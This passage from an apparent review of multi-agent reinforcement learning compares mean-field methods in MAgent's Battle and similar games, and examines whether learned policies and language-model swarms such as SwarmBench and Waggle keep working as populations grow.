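It might not. Suppose a 20 by 20 wrap-around grid splits into two equal bands, one pointing up and the other down. The 80 agents along the borders each have three matching neighbours and one that points the other way. Each receives a reward of 1 and would receive −1 if it switched, so none has a reason to change. The average reward is 1.8, or 90% of the maximum, although the order parameter is zero. On a 200 by 200 grid, only 800 of the 40,000 agents are on a border, and the average reward is 99% of the maximum. The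 average agent therefore loses less reward from the disagreement on a larger grid. Random switches can still move the borders until one band disappears, but that probably takes longer on a larger grid.

### Which algorithm wins in Battle

In Battle, the researchers trained four algorithms through 2,000 rounds of self-play each, with 64 agents per army, then had them fight one another. Mean-field Q-learning clearly beat independent Q-learning. The two had almost identical settings, so the use of neighbours' mean action is the likely reason. But independent Q-learning did far better than the mean-field actor-critic, which trains a policy network directly, so the choice between Q-learning and actor-critic mattered more than access to the neighbours' mean action. The researchers suggest that the replay buffer made Q-learning more stable.

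The researchers say they got the same ranking with 8, 144 and 256 agents but omitted those results for clarity. The larger tests probably weren't more crowded. In *SCoUT*, each army has 100 agents on a map 50 cells wide and occupies 4% of the cells, as on the default map. At that density, armies of 144 and 256 would fight on maps 60 and 80 cells wide.

*Represented Value Function Approach for Large Scale Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* repeated the comparison in 2020 with the same listed rewards, army size and length of training. It also added two new algorithms, RFQ and RFAC, which replace the plain average with a weighted one. The weights are learned, and the average covers the neighbours' states as well as their actions. Each of the six algorithms was trained three times, and randomly chosen pairs of the resulting 18 models then played about 136,000 games. A further 100,000 or so games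 tested the same models from random starting positions instead of two separate camps. The average win rates were:

| Algorithm | Separate camps, as in training | Random starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| RFAC (weighted average, actor-critic) | 75% | 94% |
| Actor-critic without an average | 72% | 58% |
| Mean-field actor-critic | 69% | 46% |
| Mean-field Q-learning | 36% | 7% |
| RFQ (weighted average, Q-learning) | 26% | 69% |
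| Independent Q-learning | 21% | 23% |

Mean-field Q-learning again did better than independent Q-learning when the armies started in separate camps. But all three actor-critic algorithms did far better than all three Q-learning algorithms, the reverse of the 2018 result. The three training runs of each algorithm differed by at most about one percentage point in that scenario, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the large gap. Some difference in the programs may explain it, but neither paper establishes the cause.

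The mean action also didn't help the actor-critic, which won 72% of its games without it and 69% with it. From random starting positions, mean-field Q-learning fell well below independent Q-learning. The 2020 paper attributes this to insensitivity to the neighbours' mean actions. Another possibility is that the network had learned to rely on averages typical of two armies marching towards each other, which would mislead it when friends and enemies start out mixed together.

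These percentages depend on the pool of opponents, and a win rate against one opponent is a poor measure of how well an army fights in general. RFQ and mean-field Q-learning were almost even against each other, at 3,983 wins to 3,941. But mean-field Q-learning won 2,465 of its 7,885 decided games against RFAC, while RFQ won none of its 7,972.

### Different types of agent

A single average makes most sense when the neighbours are similar. If a soldier's five teammates all attack and its five opponents all retreat, the mean is half attacking and half retreating, which matches none of them. In *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues (2020) keep a separate average for each type of agent. They prove that the error in the Q-value is at most Lε/2, where L limits how fast the Q-function's slope can change and ε is the average distance between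 an agent's action and its type's mean. In this example, ε is about 0.71 with one type and zero with two.

The types may be known in advance, such as the teams in a game, or the algorithm may have to infer them from behaviour. The researchers report that distinguishing between types led to better performance in three tests built on MAgent than treating all agents as one type. It also makes the input longer, since every type adds another list of action shares.

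### Estimating the average locally

The original method also has agents respond to their neighbours' previous actions, which may already be out of date. *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent a small network that predicts the current mean action from what the agent can see and the previous local average. The agent uses this prediction to choose its action, then observes what its neighbours did and corrects the network. No agent needs access to a global average or the others' policies, and each trains its own networks, so the agents don't have to be alike.

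The researchers repeated their experiments 30 times in five environments that they group under MAgent: Battle with 25 agents a side, Combined Arms, Gather, Tiger Deer and Waterworld, a continuous-space game in which 25 pursuers look for food and avoid poison. Their Q-learning version did best in all four gridworlds, and their actor-critic version did best in Waterworld, but in Tiger Deer the original mean-field Q-learning earned almost as much reward during training. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues suggest that slightly outdated information matters less when the other agents are trying to help.

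Thirty repetitions make these comparisons more reliable, but the populations were small, with at most 50 learning agents. Training separate networks also takes more computation as agents are added, so the researchers used fewer vehicles in a ride-sharing experiment than earlier studies did. They note, however, that the training can run in parallel.

### Better summaries of the population

The plain average still discards the connection between where neighbours are and what they do. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, address a similar loss in a road network rather than a gridworld. Each agent has one of 25 origin-destination pairs and chooses one of 16 routes, giving 400 categories of traveller. Apart from small fixed differences between routes, travel times depend only on how many agents use each of 56 road segments.

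Averaging the raw descriptions of travellers shows how many start at each origin and how many use each middle segment, but not which origins send traffic to which segments. This leaves the traffic on 40 of the 56 segments unknown. The researchers instead trained a network that encodes each traveller and then averages the codes. The equivalent in Battle would be to encode each neighbour's position and action together before averaging, so that the average could show whether the neighbours on a soldier's left are the ones attacking.

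With the largest dataset, the learned summary predicted rewards better than the raw average and came closer to matching models that received the true segment traffic. On average, it also did better than a model that received the shares of all 400 categories, which had more information but had to learn which parts mattered. Each model had the same number of network parameters and was trained with five seeds.

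Makkar and colleagues also prove that a correct summary of the current population may not be enough to value an action, because two populations can look identical at this step and behave differently at the next. A predator might see half its neighbours approaching the prey in both cases, but in one they will trap the prey and in the other they will wander off. Mean-field Q-learning therefore reduces non-stationarity but doesn't remove it, because the future part of a Q-value still changes as the neighbours learn.

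### Does the approximation improve with more agents?

An average over more agents fluctuates less, so one might expect mean-field methods to improve as populations grow. *Mean-Field Diffuser*, which plans from recorded games, proves an upper bound on the error that comes from using this average. The bound is proportional to H²/√N, where H is the number of steps planned and N is the number of agents, so with H fixed, a hundred times as many agents reduce it to a tenth. The paper reports some of its largest gains in reward with more than 1,000 agents.

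Enlarging a Battle board at constant density may not bring this benefit. A board ten times as wide holds a hundred times as many soldiers, but if planning an encirclement takes ten times as many steps, H² grows by a factor of 100 and the upper limit on the error becomes ten times as large, though the actual error needn't grow. The theory also assumes that agents affect one another only through the distribution of the whole population, which makes any single agent less important as N rises. But in Battle, an adjacent enemy does the same damage whether the board holds 162 soldiers or 16,200.

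### A better learner with the same incentives

None of these methods changes the reward rule. In the earlier public goods game with 100 agents, each agent still earns more by keeping its unit, whatever the others do. Independent learners may take a long time to learn this because their rewards also depend on 99 other decisions. Learners that receive the mean action can separate the effect of those decisions from the effect of their own, and should stop contributing sooner.

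The convergence theorem supports the same conclusion. When nobody contributes, no agent gains by starting alone, and none would lose if others started. This outcome is a saddle point, so the game's true payoffs satisfy the theorem's strongest condition. Under the theorem, learning then converges to the equilibrium in which the public good disappears.

The mean action might help agents cooperate in a repeated game, because agents that see what the others did last time could learn to contribute only as long as the others do. They could then reach an outcome that agents with the same reward rule but without this information would be unlikely to reach. But in a group of 100, one agent that stops contributing changes the average by only about one percentage point, which the others could easily mistake for exploration.

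Both armies in Battle earn rewards under the same rule, so the rule can't explain why one algorithm beats another. In the 2021 tests of Gather, six agents from each of five algorithms shared a map, and the agent with the most reward won. The algorithms' shares of wins always add up to 100%, so their total doesn't show whether the agents divided the food peacefully or killed one another over it.

Makkar and colleagues measure the Nash gap, the amount an agent could gain by changing its policy alone. A small gap shows that agents have learned to follow their own incentives, but the outcome may still be bad for the group. Suppose drivers can choose between a road that always takes 60 minutes and one that takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. If everyone takes the second road, nobody gains by switching, so the gap is zero even though every trip takes 60 minutes. An even split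 would cut the average trip to 45 minutes. The researchers note that a similar approach could instead look for the best policy for the whole population.

Mean-field methods could still help test whether a reward scales. A researcher could train independent and mean-field learners under the same reward rule at several population sizes and measure the designer's outcome, W(N), for both. If W(N) falls for the independent learners but stays steady for the mean-field learners, the decline was probably a learning problem. If the mean-field learners earn more individually at first but then reach an even worse outcome, the incentives are the more likely cause.

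## Whether results carry over to other population sizes and other agents

Training a thousand agents takes far more computation than training ten, so researchers often train a small group and then run the learned policy in a larger one. This policy transfer tests the learned behaviour but not the reward rule that produced it. Expecting results from small trained networks to hold for other kinds of agents, such as large language models, requires a further assumption.

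### Why a policy can run at a new size, and why it may fail there

A policy can only run in a larger group if its input keeps the same format. A soldier's window in Battle is the same size on any board, and all soldiers share one network, so adding a soldier just means running that network once more per step. For the MAPPO agents that had to choose among N targets, the input grew with N, so a network trained with N = 8 can't accept the longer input at N = 16.

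A network can run at a new population density and still perform badly. If soldiers stand at random at Battle's default density, the number in a window averages 13.5, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. At four times that density, the average is more than 11 standard deviations above the training average. Training did not correct the network's output for such views, so its actions there could be almost anything. Actual training battles do include some crowded spots, which helps.

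Keeping density constant solves only part of the problem, because agents can still converge on one place. If a gap in a wall lets one agent through per step, ten agents need ten steps to pass and a thousand agents need a thousand. Agents trained in groups of ten have never seen a long queue, and if they learned to press forward, they may block others trying to come back through the gap.

Rare mistakes also matter more as the group grows. If each agent acts correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, a group of 10 completes a step without a mistake 90% of the time. A group of 100 does so 37% of the time, and a group of 1,000 almost never does. This is a problem for tasks that require every agent to agree, though many other tasks tolerate a few mistakes.

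Mistakes can also spread when agents react to their neighbours. If each agent that goes wrong misleads 0.9 others on average, a mistake in a very large group dies out after affecting about ten agents. If each misleads 1.1 others on average, the mistake may spread through the whole group. A researcher who only watches groups of ten would have trouble telling these two policies apart.

### From 10 agents to 100 on a ring

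In *Learning to Gather without Communication*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2018) trained ten agents to gather on a ring of 13 positions. An agent received a reward of 100 when more than 80% of the population was within one position of it, and a penalty of 5 when the share was 10% or less. The gathering isn't emergent, because the agents were rewarded for it directly. However, the agents chose where to meet, and each learned separately with its own table of Q-values.

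To make the policy independent of N, the researchers divided the ring into six sectors around each agent and told it what share of the population was in each, to the nearest 10%. They then took agents that had trained in groups of ten and put a hundred of them on the same ring, without further learning. They compared these agents with a hand-written rule that heads for the centre of the population:

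| Agents and policy | Average steps until a group forms | Share of population near the best-placed agent | Share near the worst-placed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, learned | about 5 | over 80% | over 80% |
| 100, learned | 10.4 | 87% | 40% |
| 100, hand-written rule with exact positions | 5.4 | 96% | 91% |
| 100, the same rule with the coarse view | 12.1 | 80% | 28% |

The learned policy transferred with some loss. A group formed within 50 steps in 997 of 1,000 trials, but often a few agents failed to join it. The rule did slightly worse than the learned policy when it was limited to the same coarse view, which suggests that the view accounts for more of the loss than the learning does.

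The rounding may explain why. With ten agents, every share is an exact multiple of 10%, so rounding leaves each sector's share unchanged. With a hundred, up to four agents in a sector can round down to none. A lone agent apparently counts as part of its own sector, so its share is 10% in a group of ten but 1% in a group of a hundred. If that 1% rounds to zero, the straggler is in a state that no agent met in training, and its table has no useful values for that state.

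These agents depend strongly on one another because the reward requires four-fifths of the population to be in one place. That makes the result more impressive than transfer among agents that barely interact. But several agents can occupy the same position, so a hundred agents on 13 positions can't block one another the way they would on a MAgent board. Each agent also receives information about the whole ring rather than just a local view.

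El Mhamdi and colleagues claim that their groups can tolerate the sudden loss of up to 90% of the agents. They infer this because the same policies work with 100 agents and with 10, but they report no trial in which they remove 90 agents partway through. The inference is reasonable, since the agents find each other from any starting position and do better in small groups. However, the ten survivors might come from different training groups. Because each agent has its own table, they would then be a team that had never trained together.

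### Robots that share a search area

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Planetary Exploration*, Menor de Oñate and van Kampen (2026) train simulated robots to find targets in continuous two-dimensional space. All robots use the same policy, which takes simulated LIDAR readings (distances to surrounding objects, as measured by a laser scanner) as input. The number of readings need not grow with the number of robots. During training, a critic also receives a map of the whole area. The robots gain reward when they find a target and lose reward when they hit an obstacle or one another.

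Menor de Oñate and van Kampen report that the policies cooperate and work in swarm sizes and environments not used in training. The robots affect each other moderately. They can collide, and a target disappears once a robot has explored it, so two robots heading for the same target waste one trip. But most of the time, a robot can search its own area without considering the others.

A larger swarm can therefore finish sooner even if its robots have stopped cooperating. A fairer test would compare the number of targets found per robot with that of an equally large swarm whose robots cannot see one another.

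### A thousand agents that meet only at a shared limit

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) reports the largest of these transfers, running trained policies in systems of up to 1,000 agents. In its test case, an electricity grid, each agent decides when to serve its own demand for power, and average consumption across all agents must stay within the grid's capacity.

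If V₀ is an agent's own long-run reward, V₁ its average consumption and c the total capacity, the problem is to maximise the sum of V₀ while the sum of V₁ stays at or below c. A standard mathematical step turns the limit into a price, λ, so that each agent maximises

V₀ − λV₁

The price, λ, rises when agents use too much and falls when there is spare capacity. Each agent takes λ as an additional input and learns in advance how to behave at different prices. When the system runs, agents repeatedly exchange their estimates of λ with their immediate neighbours until they roughly agree. No agent needs to know N or see what the others are doing.

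With this exchange, total cost was within 0.2% of the cost under a central coordinator. Without the exchange, the same policies stayed within the grid's capacity only by postponing demand indefinitely, which would have looked like a success to someone who checked only the capacity limit.

Transfer is easy here because Amaya-Corredor and colleagues explicitly assume that no agent's action affects another agent's state. Each agent can therefore learn alone, so the training population is effectively one, and adding 999 others changes only the price in its surroundings. The researchers say this assumption rules out many multi-robot tasks and competitive games, and they name traffic congestion as a case for other methods. Among the methods they list that let agents affect each other directly, the largest experiments had between 5 and 20 agents, although those methods also had to respect their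 limits at every step, not just on average.

Even here, increasing N could cause trouble if capacity stays fixed, which is the grid's equivalent of higher density. Each agent's share c/N shrinks and the price has to rise, possibly beyond any price in training.

In Battle, a soldier's neighbours block its path, wound it and kill its targets, all effects that this assumption excludes. The thousand-agent result therefore gives no reason to expect a Battle policy to transfer. The prey in SELFish are more relevant evidence. They trained ten at a time and still formed groups when forty were run together, though they were never tested in numbers close to a thousand.

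### Language models with a local view

*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small trained networks with large language models, which are trained mostly on text and can follow written instructions. In its benchmark, SwarmBench, a separate instance of a model controls each agent on a grid. Each agent sees a 5 by 5 window, knows its own coordinates and remembers the last five rounds. It can also send an anonymous message of up to 120 characters to agents within view.

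The benchmark has five tasks:

- In Pursuit, agents catch a faster prey animal when agents or walls occupy all four cells beside it.
- In Synchronisation, each agent has a light, and the group scores when all lights are on, then all off, and so on.
- In Foraging, agents carry food to a nest and score for each delivery.
- In Flocking, agents arrange themselves into a given shape, such as a hollow square.
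- In Transport, agents push a heavy block out of an exit and then escape, scoring more the sooner they leave.

In Transport, the block moves only when at least five agents push it together. Each agent weighs 1 and pushes with a force of 2, and the block weighs 5. Four agents therefore push with a force of 8 against a combined weight of 9, which is too little, while five push with 10 against 10, which is just enough.

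Ruan and colleagues tested 13 models without any training on the tasks, with five runs of each model on each task. These are the average scores for six of them:

| Model | Pursuit | Synchronisation | Foraging | Flocking | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 9.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 0 |
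| GPT-4.1 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |

Scores are not comparable between tasks, and no model was best at everything. Five runs is also very few, given how much the results vary between runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 12.6 in Synchronisation, for example, has a standard deviation of 9.6. In Transport, only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored at all, and both have a standard deviation twice the mean, which happens when one run out of five succeeds and the rest score zero. All 13 models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

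The high Flocking scores also need careful interpretation. The task does not involve moving in a common direction, so the order parameter would be irrelevant to it. The score is the group's best progress towards the shape so far, so it never falls. Even agents moving at random would gain points whenever they drifted closer by chance, which may partly explain why weak models did fairly well.

The cooperation is also not emergent in the sense used for MAgent, because the instructions state the group's goal, tell the agents to collaborate and, in Transport, specify that five of them must push at once. The agents still have to work out who goes where, and many groups failed at that. Some crowded into a small area until they blocked the way to the food or the nest. Others formed a cluster that shared information only within itself, not with the rest of the swarm.

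Ruan and colleagues conclude that movement was more closely related to success than message content was, but their plots show a physical measure as the best single predictor of the score in only three of the five tasks. In Pursuit, the best predictor was the proportion of digits in the messages, probably because agents were sharing coordinates, and in Synchronisation it was message length.

### More language-model agents

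Ruan and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash with 8, 12 and 16 agents to test the effect of group size. Transport, run in an easier version with a square block, improved with more agents. Foraging got worse, probably because of congestion. Pursuit was best with 12 agents and Synchronisation was worst with 12, while Flocking changed little. There were so few runs that the results for 12 agents could easily be noise. The researchers describe N, the number of agents, as "agent density", so crowding may have changed too.

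The prompts contain the same instructions at every population size, and the models never learn from the score. These runs therefore test how well an instructed group performs as it grows, not whether a reward rule scales.

*LLM-Foraging* (2026) takes a more limited approach to the same problem. Each simulated robot consults its own copy of a language model, GPT-5-mini, only after delivering an item, on reaching the central zone, or after a long unsuccessful search, and a conventional controller does the driving. The language model was never tuned to a particular team size, arena or layout of resources, and its robots performed more consistently across these than robots whose controller had been optimised for one configuration. Where local cues were missing, the two groups did about equally well. This is evidence that tactical choices transfer, but because the driving was hand-built, it is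 much weaker evidence about collision avoidance or other behaviour between close neighbours.

Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Waggle*, went back to SwarmBench with larger groups. They trained one small language model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate the decisions of GPT-4o, and every agent uses the same copy. A fixed program first proposes an action from what the agent can see. The model then decides what to do, what to tell its neighbours and whether to commit to a plan, and further fixed code discards repeated or outdated messages. The table compares this system with two controls, one that sends no messages and one that follows a hand-written local rule:

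| Task | Agents | No messages | Hand-written rule | Waggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 16 | 1.71 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Pursuit | 32 | 1.30 | 2.20 | 2.64 |
| Pursuit | 64 | 7.00 | 6.19 | 8.23 |
| Foraging | 16 | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.55 |
| Foraging | 32 | 0.89 | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| Foraging | 64 | 2.86 | 2.33 | 4.33 |
| Synchronisation | 16 | 0.30 | 4.20 | 5.80 |
| Synchronisation | 32 | 0.10 | 2.80 | 5.00 |
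| Synchronisation | 64 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 4.20 |

Waggle scored highest of the three every time, but most of the rise in its Pursuit score doesn't reflect better teamwork. The control without messages also rose, from 1.30 at 32 agents to 7.00 at 64. With enough agents, some will probably end up on all four sides of the prey without planning to. Waggle caught twice as many prey as this control at 32 agents but only 18% more at 64.

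By contrast, all three methods did worse at synchronisation as the group grew. One agent in the wrong state spoils the score for everyone. Waggle's score fell by 28% between 16 and 64 agents, and the hand-written rule's score fell by 64%.

The differences in the table can't be attributed to N alone. In a separate test with 8 agents, Waggle scored 6.20 in Pursuit and 3.80 in Foraging, far more than with 16. The hand-written rule scored only 0.10 less than Waggle on both, so it also dropped sharply between 8 and 16 agents. This steep fall followed by a steep rise suggests that something else, perhaps the size of the map, differed between the tests.

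Zou and colleagues also froze the model and doubled the population from 64 to 128. A combined Pursuit and Foraging score rose by 12%, compared with 6% for the hand-written rule. On SILO-BENCH, where each agent holds one piece of a problem and can talk to only a few others, success fell from 68.5% to 56.8%. This is a fairly demanding transfer test because the agents depend heavily on one another. However, the same model's success rate with 64 agents was 58.2% in the main evaluation, which used a separate set of runs, so the two 64-agent results differ by nearly as much as the loss from doubling the group.

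On average across both benchmarks, the simple hand-written rule ranked ahead of three of the seven published language-model methods that Zou and colleagues used as baselines. Neither they nor Ruan and colleagues tested small networks trained from reward on the same tasks, so their results can't show whether language models coordinate better than MAgent's agents would.

### One commander for 81 soldiers

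A different benchmark, also called *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tests how well a language model can direct a swarm of other agents, and measures accuracy, speed and cost. A model that directs well can make up for agents that would never have organised themselves.

Softmax's version of Battle is a test of this second type, although its board looks just like MAgent's. Each army has the usual 81 soldiers and one commander, an AI policy that gives one order to each of nine squads every 20 steps. A deterministic program, rather than a policy, then works out each soldier's moves and attacks. The commander sees everything its soldiers can see.

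In the original game, 81 soldiers make 1,620 decisions in 20 steps, each based on that soldier's own view. Here, one commander makes nine decisions based on all the soldiers' views combined. If the army surrounds its enemy, the commander may have ordered it to. The manoeuvre could still be clever and unexpected, but it wouldn't be evidence that 81 agents with their own views and rewards can find it together.

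The incentives also differ because the commander wins or loses with the whole army. This removes the conflict between a soldier's own kills and the army's survival, along with most of the credit assignment problem, though the commander still has to learn which of its orders helped. Doubling the size of the armies would add soldiers but no decision-makers. The port therefore can't test whether Battle's reward rule scales.

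It would be more useful for that purpose if nine squad leaders replaced the commander, each seeing only what its own squad sees and receiving its own reward. The program that moves the soldiers could stay the same. Comparing one, three and nine leaders per army would show how much coordination is lost when control is divided.

### What could hold for more capable agents

The calculations of agents' incentives should carry over best, because they depend only on the reward rule and the number of agents. A player who contributes to a large public goods game with a fixed multiplier loses reward whatever kind of network controls it, and a more capable agent would probably notice this sooner. Consistent with this, selfish programs written by language models came to dominate large groups in the simulation by Willis and colleagues.

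The arithmetic predicts behaviour only if the agent pursues its own payoff, though. The agents in SwarmBench have instructions to help the group and receive no reward. Capable agents could also use options that a MAgent soldier lacks, such as making an agreement and punishing those who break it. This would not change the payoffs of a single round, but a player might then do better by contributing.

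Crowding should also carry over, at least in part. Suppose a nest has four free cells beside it and every delivery occupies one for two steps. The swarm can then deliver at most two items per step, however many agents it has and however well they plan. Better agents could get closer to that limit by queueing or sending some agents elsewhere. The language models of early 2025 had this problem much as simpler agents would, as shown by the traffic jams and the drop in Foraging scores in SwarmBench.

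Behaviour that comes from agents' narrow views is much less likely to carry over to other agents. The foragers trained by Muñoz-Gil and colleagues gathered together because the sight of a successful neighbour was the only clue to where food was. An agent with a map, a long memory or a way to ask where food was would not need to follow anyone. Soldiers that walk around a fight to find a free target may encircle the enemy by accident, while a soldier that understood the whole battle might hold back.

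The effects of shared weights are harder to judge. Zou and colleagues prove that identical agents that start in a perfectly symmetrical situation and act without randomness can never single out one agent, for instance as a leader. They also found that giving agents random priorities helped mainly in networks with this symmetry. In principle, a swarm of copies of one language model faces the same obstacle, while a swarm of different models doesn't. In practice, differences in position and history usually break the symmetry.

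Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at the same moment. This can help in a task that needs 100 agents to agree. If each agent errs 1% of the time independently, all 100 are right 37% of the time, but if they always err together, all are right 99% of the time. Shared mistakes hurt a search party, because every agent overlooks the same place.

The learning problems described earlier don't necessarily affect an agent that already understands its task. A language model told that two hunters must strike together doesn't have to learn this through hundreds of failed attacks. Those problems could return if researchers used rewards to train language models in groups, as Ruan and colleagues propose to do with SwarmBench.

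Testing any of this at MAgent's scale would be slow. In *LLM-Foraging*, one call to the model took about 6.6 seconds. If every agent called its model at every step, a game with 1,000 agents and 1,000 steps would need a million calls, which would take about 76 days run one after another. Running all agents in parallel would cut that to under two hours per game, but training from reward takes many thousands of games.
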